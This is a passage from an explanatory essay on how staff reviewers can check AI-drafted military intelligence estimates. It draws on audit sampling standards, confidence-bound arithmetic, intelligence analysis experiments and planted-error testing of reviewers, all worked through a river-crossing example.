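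Under the PCAOB's standard, auditors project the errors in a sample only to the items from which they drew it. If they divided the items into groups, they make a separate projection for each group and add the results. ISA 530, which calls these groups strata, gives an example in which a fifth of the items make up 90 percent of an account's value and the auditor samples only those. The sample supports a conclusion about that 90 percent, and the auditor must deal with the remaining 10 percent separately.

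For the river estimate, finding no errors in the 32 easy claims supports a conclusion only about those claims. Lavender's manual check did sample the hard claim, but by the same rule its result would not cover names the army added later by lowering the threshold.

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) shows how a projection by stratum works with AI-written claims. Experts examined 100 claims about heart disease that an AI verifier had accepted, and found five errors. Of the claims that a second AI judge had disputed, 27.3 percent were wrong, compared with 2.2 percent of claims chosen at random. Disputed claims were more common in the sample than in the full set, so the researchers weighted the results and estimated an overall error rate of 3.2 percent rather than 5 percent. Because the experts found so few errors, the true rate could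 plausibly be from 0.7 to 6.7 percent.

PCAOB's *AS 1105* also lets auditors pick items because they look important or suspicious, but it doesn't let them project the results to the whole population. A reviewer who checks the five strangest of a draft's 40 claims may well find more errors than a random check would. But if all five are right, the reviewer still can't use that to estimate the error rate in the other 35. *AS 1105* also says that more evidence of one type cannot make up for its poor quality. The same applies to a reviewer who responds to doubts about intent by checking more place names.

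The rules also cover items that auditors select but then cannot test. Under ISA 530, an auditor who can't carry out the planned test or a suitable alternative must count the item as an error, but the PCAOB's standard lets the auditor leave the item untested if counting it as wrong would not change the conclusion. Suppose a reviewer's random sample includes the judgment about the enemy commander's intent, which nobody can test tonight, and the reviewer checks a claim about a bridge instead. Repeated substitutions would turn a random sample of the draft into a sample of its easy claims. Counting every untestable judgment as false would be too harsh for military estimates, but the reviewer should at least report those judgments as untested.

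Sampling a draft's claims also can't reveal what the drafter left out. The PCAOB points out that an auditor can't find unrecorded bills by sampling recorded ones, and suggests looking at payments the company made later. In the earlier example where trains brought fuel to the enemy brigade at night, even checking all 40 claims might not lead the reviewer to the trains. The reviewer would have to start with photographs of the railway and see whether the draft accounted for them.

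Under ISA 530, auditors may dismiss an error as a one-off only in extremely rare circumstances, after extra work has made them highly certain that it doesn't affect the remaining items. If several errors have something in common, such as a location or a period, the auditor may look up every other item with that feature. A reviewer who finds two wrong locations from the same patrol report could likewise look up the other items from that report. These rules seem likely to last, since the board that writes the international standards proposed changes to three related standards in August but not to ISA 530 (IAASB, 2026).

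### Why 59 clean items are needed

If 5 percent of a large set of claims are false, the chance that a random sample contains no false claims is 0.95 raised to the size of the sample. That is 5.1 percent for 58 claims and 4.8 percent for 59. A reviewer who checks 59 random claims and finds no errors can therefore put the error rate below 5 percent with 95 percent confidence, because if the rate were 5 percent or more, a sample of that size would include an error at least 95 percent of the time.

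Oak Ridge National Laboratory's guide to testing batches of nuclear fuel gives the general formula and also covers samples that contain some defects. In a similar example from the PCAOB, an auditor who checks 60 items and finds no departures from a company's procedures may conclude that the risk of the departure rate exceeding 5 percent is acceptably low. If the auditor finds two or more departures, that risk may be unacceptably high.

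| Random items checked, all clean | Upper limit on the error rate, with 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 32 | 9% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

For samples of more than about 30, dividing three by the number of items gives nearly the same limit.

The formula applies to a large population, such as all the judgments a model writes in a year. In a single draft of 40 claims, the reviewer can check all 32 easy claims and learn their exact error rate, if the checks are reliable. The eight hard claims are too few for sampling to help much. One false claim would make their error rate 12.5 percent, so the reviewer would have to check all eight to be sure the rate is below 5 percent.

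The limits in the table are also too low if reviewers miss errors. If a reviewer recognises only half of the false claims, 59 clean items put the true error rate below 10 percent, not 5. The standards organisation ASTM has a standard for samples in which nobody found a defect. It allows for mistakes in classifying items, but only when the rate of those mistakes is well understood, which it usually isn't for military judgments.

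### Errors that occur together

A sample of 59 judgments would have to come from at least eight drafts like the river estimate. If errors cluster within drafts, those 59 judgments provide less information than 59 unrelated ones. Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of claims the reviewer checks in each draft, and r is the correlation between errors in the same draft. If each draft's judgments are either all correct or all wrong, r is 1.

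Suppose the reviewer checks all eight judgments in each draft and r is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 7 × 0.5 = 4.5, so 59 judgments give about as much information as 13 independent ones. To match 59 independent judgments, the reviewer would need about 266 judgments from 34 drafts. Checking one judgment from each of 59 drafts would avoid the problem, because m would be 1. This method is better for estimating a model's error rate, but it leaves most of each draft unchecked.

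In the medical audit by Fox and colleagues, strict review confirmed 618 of 5,898 proposed errors, or 10.5 percent. Treating the proposals as independent gave a 95 percent confidence interval of 9.7 to 11.3 percent. Accounting for the dependence between them widened it to between 8.9 and 12.1 percent. The wider interval corresponds to a design effect of about four, so the nearly 5,900 proposals provided about as much information as 1,400 independent ones. Some proposals described the same mistake, and by one count the 618 confirmed findings came from about 265 distinct errors.

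However, clustering can make a single bad draft easier to catch. In the example of the missed trains, one false premise made five claims wrong. If those five are among the eight hard claims, a reviewer who checks two at random misses all of them with probability 3/8 × 2/7 = 0.11, compared with 0.54 when only two were false. But the reviewer has to test each claim against outside evidence, because the five false claims are consistent with one another.

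### Dividing time between easy and hard claims

Survey statisticians have a rule for dividing a sample between groups when some cost more to examine than others. As SAS's *The SURVEYSELECT Procedure* sets it out, the number of items to sample from each group should be proportional to:

N × S ÷ √C

N is the number of items in the group, S is how much they vary, and C is the time or money needed to examine one. For claims that are true or false, S is the square root of e × (1 − e), where e is the error rate. S is largest when half the claims are false, because the result of a check is then hardest to guess.

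A reviewer following the rule still samples hard claims, because the sampling rate falls only with the square root of the effort needed to check a claim. A hard claim in the river estimate takes 16 times as much effort to check as an easy one, and the square root of 16 is 4. If both groups vary equally, the reviewer should sample hard claims at a quarter of the rate for easy ones. But if 2 percent of easy claims and 20 percent of hard claims are false, S is 0.14 for the easy claims and 0.40 for the hard ones, and the reviewer should sample hard claims at about 0.7 times the rate for easy ones.

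The table shows how the rule applies to a reviewer with three hours. In the first row, the reviewer checks every easy claim and then rereads the judgments.

| How the reviewer divides 180 minutes | Easy claims checked | Hard claims checked | Time on hard claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| All easy claims first | 32 | 0 | 20 minutes of rereading |
| By the rule, equal variability | 18 | 1.1 | 90 minutes |
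| By the rule, error rates of 2 and 20 percent | 9.3 | 1.7 | 133 minutes |

For the river estimate, the rule gives 1.7 hard claims to check. Rounding up to two leaves time for four easy ones. Wright (2016), in *Two Optimal Exact Sample Allocation Algorithms*, notes that the version of this rule that ignores how long each check takes, known as Neyman allocation, rarely gives whole numbers, and offers methods that do. The reviewer also has to guess the error rates before starting, perhaps from earlier drafts.

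A more serious limitation is that the rule minimises uncertainty about the draft's overall error rate for a given amount of work. A commander with one reserve has little use for that rate and needs to know whether a false claim would change tonight's decision. In the table's last row, the reviewer has only about a 21 percent chance of checking the hard claim about the enemy commander's intent, and the rule gives that claim no priority over a minor judgment that takes as much work to test.

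To deal with this, the PCAOB tells auditors to examine individually any item for which they can't justify the risk of sampling, such as one whose error could by itself make the accounts materially wrong, and to sample from the rest. In the river estimate, the reviewer might individually check the northern bridge's load limit and the judgment about intent. Checking both takes 85 minutes, leaving 95 for a sample of the other 38 claims.

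## How to review the judgments in an estimate

Suppose the reviewer of the river estimate has two hours before the commander decides where to send the reserve. A full check of one hard claim takes 80 minutes, so there isn't time for two. Shorter tests can still show whether a judgment has support, whether it fits the draft's other claims and how much the decision depends on it.

### Choosing what to test

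In this example, the commander will send the reserve to the river if the chance of a crossing within 72 hours is above 40 percent. The draft calls a crossing unlikely, which in ODNI's vocabulary means 20 to 45 percent, so the word doesn't show whether the chance is above 40 percent. The staff officer should ask the model for a number (it gives 30 percent here) but not show it to the reviewer yet.

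The staff officer can also turn the 40 claims into questions, such as "Are the battalions ready for a night crossing?" The reviewer then knows what the draft covers but not its answers, and can mark the questions whose answers might change where the reserve goes. These questions include those about the northern bridge's load limit and five of the eight judgments.

The reviewer can decide how much time to give each claim by multiplying the chance that it is false by the chance that the error would change the decision. If the judgment about intent has a 30 percent chance of being false, and half of such errors would send the reserve to the wrong place, the product is 15 percent. For the location of the headquarters, it might be 2 percent times 10 percent, or 0.2 percent. These figures are guesses, but they are good enough to keep the reviewer from spending too much time on the location.

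| Task | Claim | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Mark the questions that matter | All 40 | 10 |
| Look up the record | The northern bridge bears 60 tonnes | 5 |
| Write an independent estimate | A crossing within 72 hours is unlikely | 35 |
| Look for expected signs | The enemy commander means to hold the east bank | 25 |
| Change an assumption | Two battalions are not ready | 15 |
| Add up the probabilities | The chance of a crossing on each night | 5 |
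| Compare past judgments with outcomes | The enemy will answer the reserve's move with artillery | 10 |
| Write the review | | 15 |

Listing the questions may also reveal a gap. The draft covers how the enemy would react if the reserve moved to the river, but not what the enemy would do if the reserve left for the other sector, and the commander needs to know both.

### What helped intelligence analysts

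Intelligence agencies teach their analysts structured techniques for weighing evidence. One of the best known is the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). The analyst draws a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, then rates how consistent each piece of evidence is with each hypothesis. The analyst favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, regardless of how much evidence supports it.

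*The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) tested the technique (ACH) on 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation, with an average of 14 months' experience. A randomly chosen half learned ACH in a half-day session and then used it, while the others worked however they liked. Each analyst had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to, given each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 characteristics were in it. If the characteristics are independent of one another within each tribe, the probability that he is from the Conda tribe is 46 percent, and the probabilities for the other three are 31, 15 and 8 percent.

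Nine of the 25 analysts who used ACH chose Conda, as did eight of the 24 others who reached a conclusion. The analysts also gave a probability for each tribe, and the research team published those results separately in 2018. The table shows how far, on average, the probabilities were from the correct ones.

| Source of the probabilities | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Random numbers | 33 |
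| Analysts using ACH | 26 |
| Analysts not using ACH | 21 |
| All 50 analysts | 23 |
| All 50, with each analyst's figures adjusted to total 100 percent | 15 |
| The average of those adjusted figures | 9 |

The gap between the two groups of analysts could be due to chance. Each analyst's probabilities should have totaled 100 percent, but the totals averaged 177 percent with ACH and 154 percent without it. Adjusting the probabilities as little as possible to total 100 percent removed about a third of the error. Averaging across analysts removed more of it, and groups of two or three were enough for most of that gain.

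Some of this improvement is automatic. The same adjustment cut the error of random numbers from 33 points to 21, and averaging reduced their error about as much as it reduced the analysts'. But averaging also made the analysts' ranking of the four tribes more accurate, which it did not do for random numbers, so a second opinion added some real information.

ACH made analysts much better at recognising which characteristics were useful, but it didn't improve their probabilities. Only three of the 25 analysts using ACH took account of the tribes' population shares, compared with 13 of the 25 in the other group. Five of the ACH group followed the rule of counting just the evidence against each hypothesis, and nine reached a conclusion that did not match their own table. The experiment therefore shows how newly trained analysts use ACH, and analysts who followed the method more closely might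 do better. The experiment also used a single puzzle with exact figures, which real intelligence seldom provides.

A reviewer can confirm in a minute that every cell in an estimate's ACH table has a rating, but checking whether the conclusion follows from the table is more useful.

### Writing an estimate before reading the draft's conclusion

*The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, warns that AI-generated assessments sound authoritative and that analysts may give them too much weight. A reviewer who writes an answer before reading the draft can compare the two.

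To check the forecast of a river crossing, the reviewer spends 35 minutes with the source reports. The reviewer can start with how often similar events have happened, which many of the British analysts ignored. If 20 enemy brigades have massed beside a river in this war and six of them crossed within three days, the starting figure is 30 percent. The reviewer raises it to 45 percent because the brigade has brought up extra artillery, then opens the draft and sees that the draft's forecast is 30 percent.

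The reviewer can't tell from the gap who is right, but can now ask why the draft gave the artillery so little weight. The two figures are also on opposite sides of the commander's 40 percent threshold, and their average, 37.5 percent, is too close to it to be reassuring.

Agreement between the two answers would have meant little if both came from the same incomplete evidence, such as drone reports that missed the fuel trains. The same is true of auditors' independent estimates.

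### Looking for signs of the enemy's intent

The reviewer can't look up tonight whether the enemy commander means to hold the east bank. But a brigade that intends to stay should behave differently from one that intends to cross. For example, a brigade that intends to stay might lay mines on its own side of the river and leave its bridging vehicles in the rear. The reviewer lists such signs, then spends the rest of the 25 minutes looking for them in recent photographs and reports.

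A sign is useful only if it is more likely under one explanation than the other. Suppose 60 percent of brigades planning to stay will lay mines within a few days, compared with 30 percent of those planning to cross. If the reviewer starts with a 70 percent chance that the enemy plans to stay, and clear photographs then show no mines, the chance falls to 57 percent. Heavy radio traffic alone would not change the initial 70 percent if both kinds of brigade use their radios equally.

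People find it hard to choose signs that would show whether an estimate is right. In an experiment by Dhami and colleagues, 18 of the analysts listed 68 things to watch for in future, as a step in the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). Of these, 22 could have supported the analyst's conclusion, 19 could have counted against it, and 27 could have done either, depending on the circumstances. Next to each sign, the reviewer should write what the enemy would probably do if the draft were wrong. If that is the same as the sign, the sign is not worth looking for.

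It also helps to decide in advance what a missing sign would mean. Dhami and colleagues cite earlier research in which people were less inclined to dismiss conflicting evidence after imagining how they would have responded if it had pointed the other way.

This test can fail if the enemy lays mines for show. It can also fail if nobody has photographed the stretch of bank where mines would be, because then seeing no mines isn't evidence. If the reviewer needs a new drone flight, the test will take far longer than 25 minutes.

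### Changing the assumption behind a judgment

ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (Intelligence Community Directive 203) requires analysts to separate information from judgments. It also has rules for assumptions, which it defines as "suppositions used to frame or support an argument". Analysts should state an assumption when an argument depends on it or when it fills an important gap in the information. They should also explain how the judgment would change if the assumption were wrong.

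The draft's claim about readiness shows why this matters. A reviewer could separate it as follows:

- **Information:** Drones have seen no fuel trucks on the road to the brigade for two days.
- **Assumption:** The brigade gets all its fuel by that road.
- **Judgment:** Two of the brigade's three battalions are not ready for a night crossing.

The model may have written down only its judgment, without the assumption behind it. Once the assumption is written down too, a reviewer with a map has a reason to ask about the railway.

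The reviewer can then work out how much the forecast depends on readiness. Suppose the chance of a crossing is 10 percent if the two battalions are not ready and 60 percent if they are. The draft's overall figure of 30 percent implies that it is 60 percent sure they are not ready:

0.60 × 10% + 0.40 × 60% = 30%

If the reviewer is only 40 percent sure, the result changes:

0.40 × 10% + 0.60 × 60% = 40%

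That is the commander's threshold, so a modest doubt about fuel is enough to put the decision in question. The calculation takes about 15 minutes, most of it spent agreeing on the 10 and 60 percent figures. It doesn't show whether the battalions have fuel, and it can miss an assumption that nobody wrote down. Changing one assumption at a time can also understate the danger if two are likely to fail together.

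Analysts seldom check how sensitive their conclusions are to a change in assumptions unless prompted. In the British experiment, 25 analysts used analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which calls for this check, and 15 of them did it. Only one of the 25 other analysts did. The ACH group was no more accurate, however, so the check is better seen as a way to find what to investigate next.

Directive 203 is still in force and appears in ODNI's official list, *Intelligence Community Directives*. James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, signed the present version on 2 January 2015, and two later technical amendments concern the office that handles analysts' complaints and annual training in the standards. ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence*, a separate directive on how agencies manage AI, refers readers to Directive 203 for analytic bias. An opinion article, The Cipher Brief's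 *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform*, argues that the standards should also cover the data an analyst gave an AI, the prompts and the reasons for choosing a model. Records of these would help a reviewer find out whether the model received the railway photographs.

### Adding up the draft's probabilities

Suppose one of the draft's judgments about timing is that the brigade has a 15 percent chance of first crossing on the first of the next three nights, 20 percent on the second and 20 percent on the third. The brigade can cross for the first time on only one of those nights, so the figures should add up to the chance of a crossing within 72 hours. They add up to 55 percent, but the draft's forecast is 30 percent.

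The British analysts' probabilities for the four tribes totalled far more than 100 percent, but when they judged only whether the man was friendly or hostile, the two probabilities totalled close to 100. Splitting the question into more possibilities seems to have inflated their answers. This suggests doubting the nightly figures, which may be too high, although a language model might not make the same error.

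The smallest adjustment that makes the four figures agree lowers each nightly chance by 6.25 points and raises the overall chance by the same amount, to about 36 percent. This is a reasonable compromise, but it adds no evidence about the enemy. The check takes five minutes and finds only contradictions between the figures. If the nightly figures had been 5, 10 and 15 percent, the draft would have passed even if the brigade had been preparing to cross that evening.

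### Comparing past judgments with outcomes

According to the draft, the enemy "will" answer with artillery and stay where it is if the division moves its reserve to the river. The reviewer can check how often predictions that used "will" in the model's earlier drafts came true. Suppose the headquarters has logged 40 comparable predictions that used the word, and 26 of them, or 65 percent, came true. With so few cases, the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50 to 78 percent. The commander should read the claim as "likely" at most.

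Checking the log of the model's past predictions takes ten minutes, but it can't be done tonight if no log exists. A log also can't include outcomes for predictions whose condition never occurred. For example, if past commanders kept their reserves where they were, nobody learned how the enemy would have responded to a move. And a new version of the model may behave differently from the one that produced the log.

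Researchers compared human intelligence analysts' forecasts with what happened and found that the analysts had been too cautious on average, and that correcting for this made the forecasts more accurate. Applying the same correction to a language model without checking how its own past forecasts turned out would be a mistake, because the model may be overconfident.

### Planting errors to test reviewers

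A headquarters can also test its reviewers by planting false claims in practice drafts and counting how many they catch. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system used in airports, which projects images of weapons or explosives into X-rays of passengers' bags. Screeners who spot one learn immediately that it was a test, and those who fall below a set standard must retrain.

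One reason to do this is that people are more likely to miss things that seldom appear. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched artificial images of baggage. When the share of images containing a target fell from 50 percent to 1 percent, the share of targets they missed quadrupled. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports a similar pattern in a game whose players look for illegal items. Players found 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time.

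If reviewers behave the same way, a more accurate model could lead them to miss a larger share of its remaining errors. Planting errors for them to find might counteract this. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, and one display in ten contained a T. Adding 50 displays with feedback, many or all of which contained a T, helped the students find more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, and false alarms stayed rare.

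When the students had two kinds of target to find, how much the extra displays helped them find each kind depended on how often those displays contained it. Wrong place names are the easiest errors to plant, but planting them would probably train reviewers to look for wrong place names. To test how reviewers handle judgments, a headquarters should plant a flawed one, such as a claim that the enemy means to stay when the same draft reports bridging vehicles moving forward.

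Planted errors can also make people too suspicious. In two experiments, Chen and Howe had either two people search each image or one person search it among many extra images that all contained a target. The extra images raised the share of images with a target from 4 to 44 percent. People then found more real targets but also raised more false alarms, with no convincing improvement in their ability to tell images with a target from those without. A headquarters should therefore count how many sound judgments its reviewers reject, as well as how many errors they catch.

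Planting errors in drafts can give a rough idea of how many real errors reviewers miss. If reviewers catch six of ten planted errors and also find three real ones, the drafts probably contained about five real errors, because 3 ÷ 0.6 = 5. With only ten planted errors, the true number could plausibly be from four to ten. The estimate also assumes that the real errors were as easy to notice as the planted ones, which is doubtful for judgments.

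The comparison with airports has a more basic weakness, which is that a screener who looks directly at a gun will usually recognise it, but a reviewer can read a false judgment about intent five times and still believe it. False judgments also may not be rare. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most missed rare targets to lapses of attention. If that is right, the research probably applies better to checking a long list of load limits than to judging what an enemy commander wants.

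Planted errors also create a new risk. Someone must keep a list of them, and the practice drafts must never reach a commander.

### Reporting what the review did not test

A reviewer's note should let the commander see which judgments the review tested and how they fared. A count such as "six of 40 claims reviewed" is accurate but doesn't help with the decision. For the river estimate, the note might read:

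> This review does not support treating a crossing within 72 hours as unlikely. The draft gives a 30 percent chance, but its figures for the three nights add up to 55 percent, and the reviewer's own estimate, written before reading the draft, was 45 percent. The draft's forecast depends on its judgment that two battalions are not ready, which in turn depends on no fuel arriving by rail. Nobody has checked whether fuel is arriving, and photographs of the rail town would be the most useful new evidence. The reviewer found no minefields on the east bank, which slightly weakens the judgment that the enemy means to stay. The model's past predictions of enemy reactions came true about two-thirds of the time. The northern bridge's load limit matches the engineers' register. The reviewer did not check the other 31 factual claims or test the remaining three judgments, so this review is no reason to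 trust those three more than before. One of them also depends on a fuel shortage and deserves less trust until someone checks the railway.

A reviewer should trust an untested judgment as much as the drafter's record on similar judgments warrants. If there is no such record, the reviewer should say that the judgment's reliability is unknown, even if the estimate stated the bridge's load limit correctly.

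ODNI also forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. "A crossing is unlikely" describes the event, while "confidence in this judgment is low" describes the evidence. A reviewer who found little support for the draft's forecast may need to change only the statement of confidence.

### When the review costs more than the draft saved

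A two-hour review may take more time than the model saved. Suppose a headquarters produces 20 drafts a week and each saves a staff officer three hours, for a total of 60. Reviewing every draft for two hours would take 40 hours. If only four drafts affect major decisions, the headquarters could spend two hours on each of them and 15 minutes on each of the other 16, for a total of 12 hours. Estimates that people write need review too, so not all of this time is added by using AI.

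AI can also do some of the reviewing. The Cipher Brief argues that testing alternative hypotheses used to take a lot of time and labour, and that AI tools can now do it at scale. A model could plausibly take only seconds to add up the nightly probabilities or suggest signs to look for. But it is a poor substitute for the independent estimate, because it may make the same errors as the drafter.

The objection is strongest when the decision is important and the model's estimate saved only an hour. The reviewer then does much of the work of writing an estimate just to make an independent one. It may be better for a person to write the estimate and for the model to look for objections to it. If the commander can't wait for either, the reviewer can spend ten minutes finding the judgment the decision depends on and tell the commander that nobody has tested it.
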